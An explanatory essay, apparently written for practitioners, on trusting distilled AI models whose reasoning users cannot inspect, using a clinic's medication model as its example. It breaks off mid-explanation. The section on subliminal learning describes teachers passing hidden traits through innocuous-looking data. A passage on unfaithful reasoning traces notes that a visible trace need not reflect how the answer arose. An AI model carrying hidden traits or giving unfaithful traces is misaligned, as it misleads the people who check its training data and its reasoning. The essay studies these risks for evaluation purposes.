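# How users can rely on distilled AI models whose reasoning they cannot inspect

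## What distillation copies and what it leaves out

Knowledge distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained to reproduce them is the student. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, so they cost less to run, answer faster and fit on hardware that could not hold the teacher. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller or specialised versions, and some, including OpenAI, offer tools that let business customers make a custom-trained version.

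People now use the word "distillation" rather loosely. *The distillation panic*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, points out that a developer may use a large model to write a first batch of data, train a small specialised model on it (one that turns PDFs into clean text, for instance), and then use the small model to produce data for something else. It is then hard to say how much of the final product came from the large model.

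Suppose a clinic has bought a small student model that answers multiple-choice questions about medication. A pharmacist types in a question, and the model returns only its chosen option and a confidence score, "B, 87%". The vendor says the teacher was a large, well-regarded model. Whether the pharmacist has good reason to act on the answer depends partly on what the student learned from the teacher during training, which is less than the phrase "knowledge distillation" suggests.

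### The soft-label loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name. Their models were classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, which is also what the clinic's model does when it picks an option. For each class the network computes a raw score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

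$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Suppose the clinic's question concerns a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants a painkiller: which of ibuprofen, paracetamol and codeine carries the greatest risk of bleeding? Suppose also that the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0 (again, invented numbers). A developer can then choose among these training targets:

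| Target | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Codeine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The teacher's two rows rank the options in the same order but differ in how much the unlikely options count. Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets, and they argue that much of the useful information is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. In their example, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The ratio between these probabilities carries information about what this 2 looks like, but at temperature 1 both are so close to zero that they have almost no influence on training. Raising the temperature increases their influence.

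The student then trains on a weighted sum of two errors. In a form close to the one in *KDExplainer* (2021), with a scaling factor from Hinton and colleagues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{s}(1)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,T^{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{t}(T)\,\|\,p^{s}(T)\big)$$

where $p^t$ and $p^s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct option. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p^t_i \log(p^t_i/p^s_i)$, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. (Hinton and colleagues wrote this term as a cross-entropy too. The two versions differ by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so they train the student identically.) The factor $T^2$ is there because the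 gradients from the soft term shrink roughly as $1/T^2$; without it, a developer who raised the temperature would also be turning down the teacher's influence. The best results generally came with considerably less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher.

Distillation works well. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the normal way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the soft targets for the other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like.

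So a student can learn more than the right answers, but what it learns is still knowledge as Hinton and colleagues defined it, "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". Both terms of the loss assess the student's outputs, and neither refers to how the teacher computed its own. In the warfarin example, the student learns that paracetamol is a nearer miss than codeine but not why, and it may reach the same probabilities by a quite different route. The soft term also does not depend on whether the teacher is right. If the teacher had put 0.87 on codeine, the student would lower that term by doing the same. A student's fidelity (how closely it matches its teacher) is therefore separate from whether either of them is right.

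*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that when the teacher is too accurate and too confident, its soft targets start to look like plain labels, and the advantage of distillation disappears. As the paper's title indicates, a bank can also distil a neural network into a student model whose workings its staff can read. The clinic's difficulty comes from the kind of student its vendor chose and the material the vendor trained it on.

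### Answers, rationales and internalised steps

A language model is in effect a classifier that runs repeatedly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which contains about 152,000 tokens in Alibaba's first Qwen models. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can apply the soft-label loss at every step. A developer who has only the teacher's text instead trains the student to predict that text, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In both cases, what the student learns depends heavily on what the text contains.

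In answer-only distillation, the training text contains questions and the teacher's final answers. The clinic's student was trained this way. In rationale distillation, the text also includes the teacher's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. The student is trained to produce both the trace and the answer.

Rationales help, though not always by much. Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025), in *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, distilled a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters into one with 1.8 billion, once with rationales in the training data and once without. On 27 difficult language and reasoning tasks, the student averaged 17.8% before distillation, 23.1% after distillation without rationales and 24.4% after distillation with them, while the teacher scored 47.4%. The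 1.3-point gain from rationales is small, and it is less reliable because the researchers reported the best of many saved versions of each student. Rationales also lowered scores on some tasks, such as Boolean expressions, where the student scored 42.4% without them and 34.8% with them. An earlier OpenAI model wrote the rationales, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token. The experiment does clearly show that a student can remain far below its teacher with either kind of training.

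Many distilled models write out their reasoning. The best-known family is the series of students that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its reasoning model R1, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Like R1, these students write a long trace and then an answer. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they include models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of 8 billion built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1. DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for correct answers, but copying the traces evidently worked better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the directly trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics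 competition for school students, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%.

Long reasoning traces are slow and expensive to generate, so other researchers try to keep their benefit by moving the intermediate computation inside the network, an approach called internalised reasoning. *Masked Distillation*, a paper by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this on grade-school arithmetic and a number puzzle called Countdown. The teacher is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out its reasoning, and the students have half a billion parameters. Some students trained on the teacher's full trace and solution. Others trained to predict the solution from the question plus a fixed allowance of 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens from the trace. With an allowance of zero and ordinary fine-tuning, this is the same as answer-only distillation.

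The same group's follow-up shows how internalising can differ from simply leaving the trace out. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, mostly used two copies of one model. The teacher copy sees the question $x$ and the first part of a reasoning trace, $z$. The student copy sees only the question. The student writes a response $y$, and at each token the training reduces

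$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{s}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi^{t}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

which is the divergence between the student's probabilities for the next token and those of a teacher that already has the reasoning in front of it. The trace therefore shapes the targets and never has to appear in what the student writes. The researchers varied the share of the trace that they hid from the student in this way, from none of it to all.

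Hiding the entire reasoning trace worked on grade-school arithmetic. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 86% without a trace and 94% with one, and the trained student scored about 92% using roughly an eighth of the teacher's tokens. That is still nearly 300 tokens, and a numerical answer takes only a few, so the student's responses presumably contain a fair amount of visible working.

The results were different for graph colouring, where the model must assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and a bare answer takes about 70 tokens. The untrained student scored 29%, the teacher 92%, and the student with fully internalised reasoning 12%. When the researchers hid between 30% and 70% of the trace, the students beat the teacher by four or five points but still wrote thousands of tokens. Students that internalised part of the trace also did well, and still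 wrote out the rest, when the researchers used a larger teacher (8 billion parameters) and a separate, smaller student (1.7 billion).

The result in that paper most relevant to the clinic comes from a side comparison, in which the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model by ordinary fine-tuning on graph-colouring questions and solutions, without traces. It scored 88.7% on new problems of a familiar kind but 11.4% on harder graphs. It scored zero on school arithmetic because it kept generating text until it ran out of room. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalisation is not feasible for graph colouring. The scores suggest a slightly different conclusion, that a student can learn to give bare answers very well within the range of its training and still fail just outside it, with no change in the length or form of its answers.

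Quantisation and pruning shrink an existing model, and vendors may combine them with distillation. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits. Pruning deletes parameters, or whole blocks of them, that contribute little. Most of the original network remains in both cases, so a compressed model that behaves like the original probably does so for much the same internal reasons. We can't assume this of a distilled model, because it is a separate network that a developer has trained to match the original's outputs.

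### Reasoning that the user cannot reach

The blank space under the clinic's answer could have more than one explanation. One is that no reasoning trace ever existed, which is the case when a model is distilled from answers alone or when training has fully internalised the reasoning. The computation that produced the answer took place in the network's activations, so there is no written record for a vendor, auditor or court to request.

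In other cases, the model writes a reasoning trace but the provider withholds it. OpenAI is the prominent example. According to its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. OpenAI protects the exact trace, which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes as the model's internal record for working through a task.

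OpenAI's main stated reason for hiding reasoning traces is to prevent distillation. Traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them valuable training data. A rival that trains on them without permission may end up with a model that has the teacher's abilities in areas such as cyberattack or biology but none of its safeguards. OpenAI also mentions intellectual property. It gave different reasons when it first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, which PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Commercial and safety motives both favor hiding the traces. A user does not need to decide which matters more, and neither motive is evidence about whether a particular hidden trace was sound.

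OpenAI tested its main reason with an experiment. It trained two versions of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact traces and the other with only what an ordinary user sees. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report, says the student with exact traces usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. The English-language report, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, mentions the advantage at high levels of computation but omits the reversal at lower ones. OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting traces can limit the transfer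 of cyberattack capability. That seems fair, but the study was internal and its results were mixed.

If a developer trains a student on the ordinary outputs of a provider like OpenAI, the training text contains answers and summaries but not the teacher's actual reasoning steps. The experiment implies that any reasoning the student writes will resemble a summary, though how well a summary can serve as an explanation is a separate question.

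Finally, a visible trace may not be what produced the answer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) holds that being able to read and question a model's trace builds users' confidence and helps to explain its answers. It may well build confidence, but Kalwar and colleagues, citing several earlier experiments, write that the correctness of a trace has no causal connection with the correctness of the answer. That claim is strong enough to need a separate examination of the errors in visible traces. If it is even partly right, a reader who checks each step of a faultless trace learns less about the answer than it seems. A trace is called faithful if it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer, and the soft-label loss does not favour faithful traces.

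### What a user can examine

How much a user can find out also depends on how the vendor supplies the model. Do and colleagues classify distillation by what the developer can see of the teacher. In black-box distillation the developer sees only the teacher's text, while white-box distillation also gives access to its output probabilities or internal states. A similar division applies to users of the finished student, but open weights, where the vendor hands over the parameter file, form a separate level.

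| Access | What the user can examine | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer, any trace or score that comes with it, and how these change when the user repeats or rewords the question | The rejected options and how close they came |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each option, and of each word in a written trace | The computation behind those probabilities |
| Open weights | Every parameter and internal activation, and the effect of altering them, in a version that nobody else can change | A readable account of the steps, unless the model writes one; often also the training data |

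For most users, including clinics, open weights are useful mainly because users can test the model as often as they like and know that the vendor has not replaced it since the last test. A specialist can also run experiments on the network. But the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and a pharmacist who opened the file would be no closer to learning why the model's answer was ibuprofen.

Token probabilities would help the pharmacist more directly. The clinic sees only text and a score, so "B, 87%" doesn't show how the other 13% is distributed. Almost all of it might be on one plausible alternative, as in the warfarin example, or it might be spread over options that nobody would consider. The clinic also doesn't know where the 87% comes from. It could be the softmax probability of the token "B", or a figure the student writes as text because its training examples contained such figures,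 and the two might not agree.

A user cannot tell from the screen whether a student model reasons in writing. The vendor may have trained it on answers alone, or the student may write a trace that the vendor's software removes before display. Response time is a hint. In the graph-colouring experiment, the teacher's responses ran to about 6,000 tokens and the bare answers to about 70, a difference anyone would notice while waiting. It is simplest to ask the vendor whether a trace exists, where the score comes from and what text the teacher supplied.

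## Two arguments for trusting the model as a source

A pharmacist who cannot see how the clinic's student reached "B, 87%" might still trust the student, as people trust a drug handbook without knowing who compiled each page. The argument from inheritance is that the teacher is reliable on questions about medication and the student gives the teacher's answers, so the student is reliable too. The argument from record does not depend on the teacher. It is that the student got almost all of a few hundred test questions right, so it will probably do well on similar ones.

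Vendors like the argument from inheritance, since a famous teacher costs nothing to mention. It is the weaker of the two.

### What agreement with the teacher guarantees

In practice, the student gives the teacher's answer most of the time but not always, so the inheritance argument depends on how closely the two models agree. The usual measure is top-1 agreement, the share of questions on which both models choose the same option. Researchers also report the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which includes differences among the rejected options.

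Suppose that every question has exactly one right answer, that the teacher is right on 95% of the clinic's questions, and that the student agrees with it on 90%. The student's accuracy then depends on where the disagreements fall. These are the extremes for 100 questions:

| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85 | 90 |
| Only the teacher right | 10 | 5 |
| Only the student right | 0 | 5 |
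| Both wrong, with the same answer | 5 | 0 |
| **Student's score** | **85** | **95** |

In the worst case, every disagreement spoils a right answer. In the best case, the student corrects all five of the teacher's errors, but it still has five disagreements left over, and on those the teacher is right. With $t$ for the teacher's accuracy, $a$ for the agreement and $s$ for the student's accuracy, the general form is

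$$t + a - 1 \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1 - |t - a|$$

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same arithmetic to warn against reading too much into agreement between models. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75% of the time, they must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if neither was used to train the other.

The bound is too loose to distinguish a student that makes 5 errors in 100 from one that makes 15, which is a big difference in a clinic. It also applies only if both figures come from questions like the clinic's. A vendor who had the right answers to those questions could grade the student directly, without using the teacher. So the bound is mainly useful when somebody has already established the teacher's accuracy and the vendor has many similar questions, without known answers, on which to compare the two models.

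### How well students copy

Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers only on a teacher's probabilities, then measured how often student and teacher agreed. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. Agreement was lower on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they distilled a group of five networks into one, their best training recipe reached 86%. At 86% agreement, a teacher with 95% accuracy could have a student with accuracy anywhere between 81% and 91%.

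The gap remained even when teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student's size does not explain it. A perfect copy was possible, because the student could have the same parameters as the teacher, but ordinary training did not find it. One such student agreed with its teacher on about 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. It reached the teacher's solution only when the researchers mixed enough of the teacher's finished parameters into its starting parameters.

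Another result from Stanton and colleagues weakens the argument from inheritance even more. They distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher, and it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement evidently came from student and teacher both being right, so a vendor who quotes a high agreement figure may be indirectly reporting the student's accuracy.

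Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, give fidelity a larger role. They trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on correct labels, and varied the amount of data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, the student trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and the distilled student 61%. With the full set, distillation added only about two percentage points. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the gain rose with fidelity, although fidelity never reached 100%. Copying the teacher seems to matter most when the student has little training data.

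The evidence from language models gives less support for judging a student by its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5% of answers in MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems. But across the mathematical tasks, the teacher's performance had essentially no correlation with how much the student gained. A 1.5-billion-parameter student did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and worse with the 14-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the teacher on the task mattered much more, and without it a student could lose up to 40% of its performance. The clinic's vendor advertises the teacher's size and reputation, but the pharmacist might do better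 to ask whether the teacher had any training in pharmacy.

Ramesh and colleagues also correlated the students' performance with their agreement with the teacher. Most of the correlations were close to zero, but the one on MultiArith was strongly negative, at −0.63. That is puzzling if "performance" means the students' scores, because agreeing with a teacher that is almost always right is nearly the same as being right. It probably means the students' improvement, which is how the paper's text describes a nearby analysis. If so, agreement is a poor guide to how much distillation helped, but the bound still holds.

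All of these figures are averages over test questions. A user may worry more that the student follows its teacher on familiar questions and falls back on its old habits when a question is new. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, devised a way to look for this. They collected responses from distilled students that write out their reasoning, and passed each response back through the teacher, the distilled student, and the student as it was before distillation. For every sentence they calculated how probable each model found it, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They then sorted the sentences:

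- If the three probabilities are close, the sentence is shared.
- If the teacher's probability is well above the original student's, the sentence comes from the teacher. (An invented case would be 0.6 for the teacher, 0.2 for the original student and 0.7 for the distilled one.)
- If the original student's is well above the teacher's, the sentence comes from the student's old behaviour.
- If teacher and original student are close but the distilled student differs, usually because its probability is higher, distillation has boosted something that both models could already do.

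On mathematics competition problems and graduate-level science questions, sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the students' responses on average, so the students had not simply reverted to their earlier behavior. Teacher sentences were more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. But in DeepSeek's students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, boosted sentences were more common in incorrect responses, so distillation had apparently strengthened some old behaviors that did not help.

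This is decent evidence that imitation carries over to new questions, but it is correlational. The teacher's style may be easier to maintain on easy problems, which the student would get right anyway. Liu and colleagues also do not settle whether the pattern holds in larger students. The clinic could not run the analysis because its student does not write sentences and the method needs access to the probabilities of all three models.

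### Differences that an average hides

Even when a student's accuracy equals its teacher's, the two may be right about different questions. The best measurements of this come from quantisation and pruning, which should change a model less than distillation does. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with their originals and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

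According to Dutta and colleagues, the gains and losses cancel because the margin between a model's first and second choices tends to be small where the model is wrong. A little noise in the parameters therefore changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, which helps offset the fact that a wrong answer changing at random among the three remaining options has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 4-bit quantisation, 5.0% of the right answers on a general knowledge test changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, 30 right answers would become wrong and about 53 wrong answers would change. If half of those 53 became right, the score would fall from 600 to 596. The reported average would fall by 0.4 points, although 83 answers had changed.

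This may not matter much to a pharmacist who never used the teacher, and Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might suffice when the user's task closely matches the test. It matters if the clinic is relying on someone's earlier review of the teacher's answers to specific questions, or if the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones. It also seems to matter for longer outputs, since models with many flips did noticeably worse in free-form conversation than their accuracy suggested.

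A vendor may report divergence instead of flips, and the type of divergence matters. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was almost equal to the share of tokens on which the model's first choice changed, with a median ratio of 1.05 between them. Kullback–Leibler divergence converts into changed tokens only through a factor that varies fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, Kullback–Leibler divergence was lower for the method that changed more tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. The near-equality between total variation and changed tokens broke down on computer code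 for two models. It was also measured on copies of existing networks choosing one token at a time, so the same ratio may not hold for a distilled student's final answers.

A student can also acquire a trait from its teacher that nobody thought to test for. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. A developer instructs the teacher to love cats and then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything that is not a number. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although it was never given the instruction.

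In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model, or at least behaved alike to begin with, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Later work has softened this condition but not removed it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. Afterwards, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting ran only once. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely reason for the gap: the lists carry traces of an internal direction that produces the trait in the teacher, and parts of that direction are specific to the model. Traits may transfer between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers.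 *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites an experiment in which traits crossed between model families through natural language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that a teacher's fondness for an animal reached the student through faithful paraphrases, even of text that expressed dislike of the animal, and a person reading the training data would find nothing wrong with it.

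The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed for more complicated opinions, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. Their conclusion may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models through a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Still, if a clinic's student model inherits a liking for one manufacturer's painkillers, it probably got it from training examples that visibly favour that manufacturer. The hidden route still gives the clinic reason to ask whether teacher and student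 share a base model, and it means that even clean training data does not prove that the student inherited only what the vendor intended.

### What a clean record is worth

The argument from track record avoids most of these difficulties, because if the student model answers correctly, it doesn't matter whether it copied the teacher's method or used its own.

Suppose the clinic draws 300 past questions at random, has a pharmacist establish the right answers, and finds that the student got every one right. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ questions,

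$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 questions without an error put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. One error would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%. The actual rate may be far lower. The clinic's limit is still much tighter than the bound in the earlier example, which allowed anything from 5% to 15%, and the clinic found it without needing to know which model was the teacher.

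The calculation assumes that future questions come from the same pool as the tested ones and that each test question is independent of the others. If the 300 questions are 30 questions each worded ten ways, the limit is closer to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the student did not train on the test questions, which the clinic can ensure by using its own questions.

A good overall score can hide poor performance on a particular kind of question. If only 15 of the 300 questions concern warfarin, a perfect score on those 15 still leaves an upper limit of about 18% on the error rate for warfarin questions, so a pharmacist with a warfarin patient has learned less than the overall score implies.

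### Where the record stops applying

Rare errors are the hardest to catch by testing, and in medicine they can be the most serious. Recommending methotrexate every day instead of once a week can kill a patient, but an average error rate counts it the same as a minor mistake, such as confusing two similar antacids. Suppose the student gives a dangerous answer to one question in 2,000. A test of 300 random questions will miss the problem about 86% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers down to one in 10,000, the clinic would need 30,000 questions without a dangerous answer, which is too many for a pharmacist to mark by hand. It is better to test known dangers separately, with a few hundred questions on drugs such as methotrexate and warfarin. This gives an upper limit for each danger on the list, but not for dangers that nobody thought to include.

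A record is also weak evidence about questions that differ from the tested ones. Kalwar and colleagues' answer-only student did well at graph colouring until the graphs got harder. Much smaller changes can also cause errors. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that teacher and student both classify correctly and with similar confidence. After a slight alteration to the image, the teacher still classifies it as a 3, but the student classifies it as an 8. The researchers searched for such alterations deliberately, using small image networks, so the example shows that these disagreements exist, but not how often a user would meet one. A sensible test therefore includes rewordings, misspellings and irrelevant details, and measures how often the answer changes when it shouldn't.

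A model's answers can also depend on the software around it. Providers usually place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Nief and colleagues found that a student model with a subliminally acquired preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%. Someone who tested the model without the system prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual. The clinic should therefore test the product as its staff will use it, with the vendor's instructions in place.

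The vendor may also replace the model. A track record applies only to the version that was tested, and one product name can cover several versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A vendor might also switch to a quantised copy to save money and not announce it, sincerely believing that nothing has changed because the average accuracy is the same. Some individual answers would still flip, as Dutta and colleagues found.

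Users can catch many replacements by running the same set of questions every week. By the rule of three, if a new version changes 5% of answers, a set of 60 random questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer. The clinic must first check how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, since some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If an answer changes because of a new version, that version may be no worse, but the old record no longer describes the product and the clinic needs to test again. Open weights, or a contract that fixes the version, would prevent the problem.

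### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers would object that all this testing doesn't address the real problem, which is that the pharmacist still has no idea why the answer is B. This dispute began with computer simulations, before language models existed. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its results are justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. Opacity can therefore differ between people, and an engineer can know things about the clinic's student that the pharmacist does not. But nobody can follow billions of multiplications one by one, so the student is probably essentially opaque to everyone.

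Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) accept this in *Grounds for Trust* but deny that it rules out justified belief. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People form justified beliefs by eyesight without knowing optics, and a user may likewise be justified in believing a result from a computational process that gives true results most of the time. Durán and Formanek list several grounds for thinking a process reliable: checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its output fits the world, tests of whether the result holds when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. The clinic's 300 questions and its rewordings would fit on that list, but the teacher's reputation would add little.

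Cynthia Rudin (2019) takes the opposing view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that many people wrongly assume opaque models are more accurate. For structured data with meaningful variables, simple models often do just as well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and criminal record predict rearrest about as accurately. Anyone can read those rules and notice a mistake in the data entered into them, whereas a typing error in a COMPAS form may go unnoticed. If Rudin is right, a good record does not justify choosing an opaque model when a readable one would have worked.

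Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because it got results. The comparison is fair up to a point, but aspirin is the same substance every time, while a provider can replace a hosted model overnight with one that performs similarly only on average. Past results are therefore a less lasting guide to a hosted model than to a drug.

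Rudin's argument also has limits, which she largely acknowledges. No short list of rules can answer free-form questions about medication. But much of the clinic's work is checking whether two drugs interact, and a published table of interactions is a readable, cheap way to do this that is hard to improve on. The clinic might well use the table where it applies and the student model for everything else.

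One can accept computational reliabilism without concluding that the pharmacist should act on the answer. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's output, but is not enough to justify treating a patient on that basis. The doctor must also consider questions of responsibility and the patient's own wishes.

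Every form of reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any one answer belongs to many classes at once. "B" is an answer from this student, an answer to a multiple-choice question, an answer about painkillers, and an answer about painkillers for a patient on warfarin. The student may have a different error rate in each class, and reliabilism does not determine which rate should count. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose a reference class. In practice the clinic should use the narrowest class for which it has enough tests, though the narrowest classes have the fewest tests. The clinic might avoid this choice if the "87%" beside the answer is a figure for this question alone, as it appears to be, but the clinic would have to check that.

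## Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy

Suppose the clinic looks back at every answer that its student scored at about 87% and finds that 87% of them were right. Scores at that level are then calibrated. A model is calibrated overall if the same holds at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. The pharmacist's one answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome could prove that 87% was the correct figure. The generality problem therefore remains, because the score fixes the reference class as all the answers with the same score, and that class may be a poor match for the patient. If half of the answers scored at 87% concern antacids and are right 99% of the time, and the other half concern warfarin and are right 75% of the time, the scores are perfectly calibrated at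 that level but 12 points too high for a patient on warfarin.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers. With $N$ answers in total and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

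$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose the clinic gives its student 100 questions that are harder than the earlier 300 (these numbers are invented too). The student answers 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right. It answers the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 22 right. Its accuracy is 0.80 in one group and 0.55 in the other, so

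$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.08$$

On average, the scores are eight percentage points too high.

The pharmacist also needs right answers to have higher scores than wrong ones, which is a different property. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

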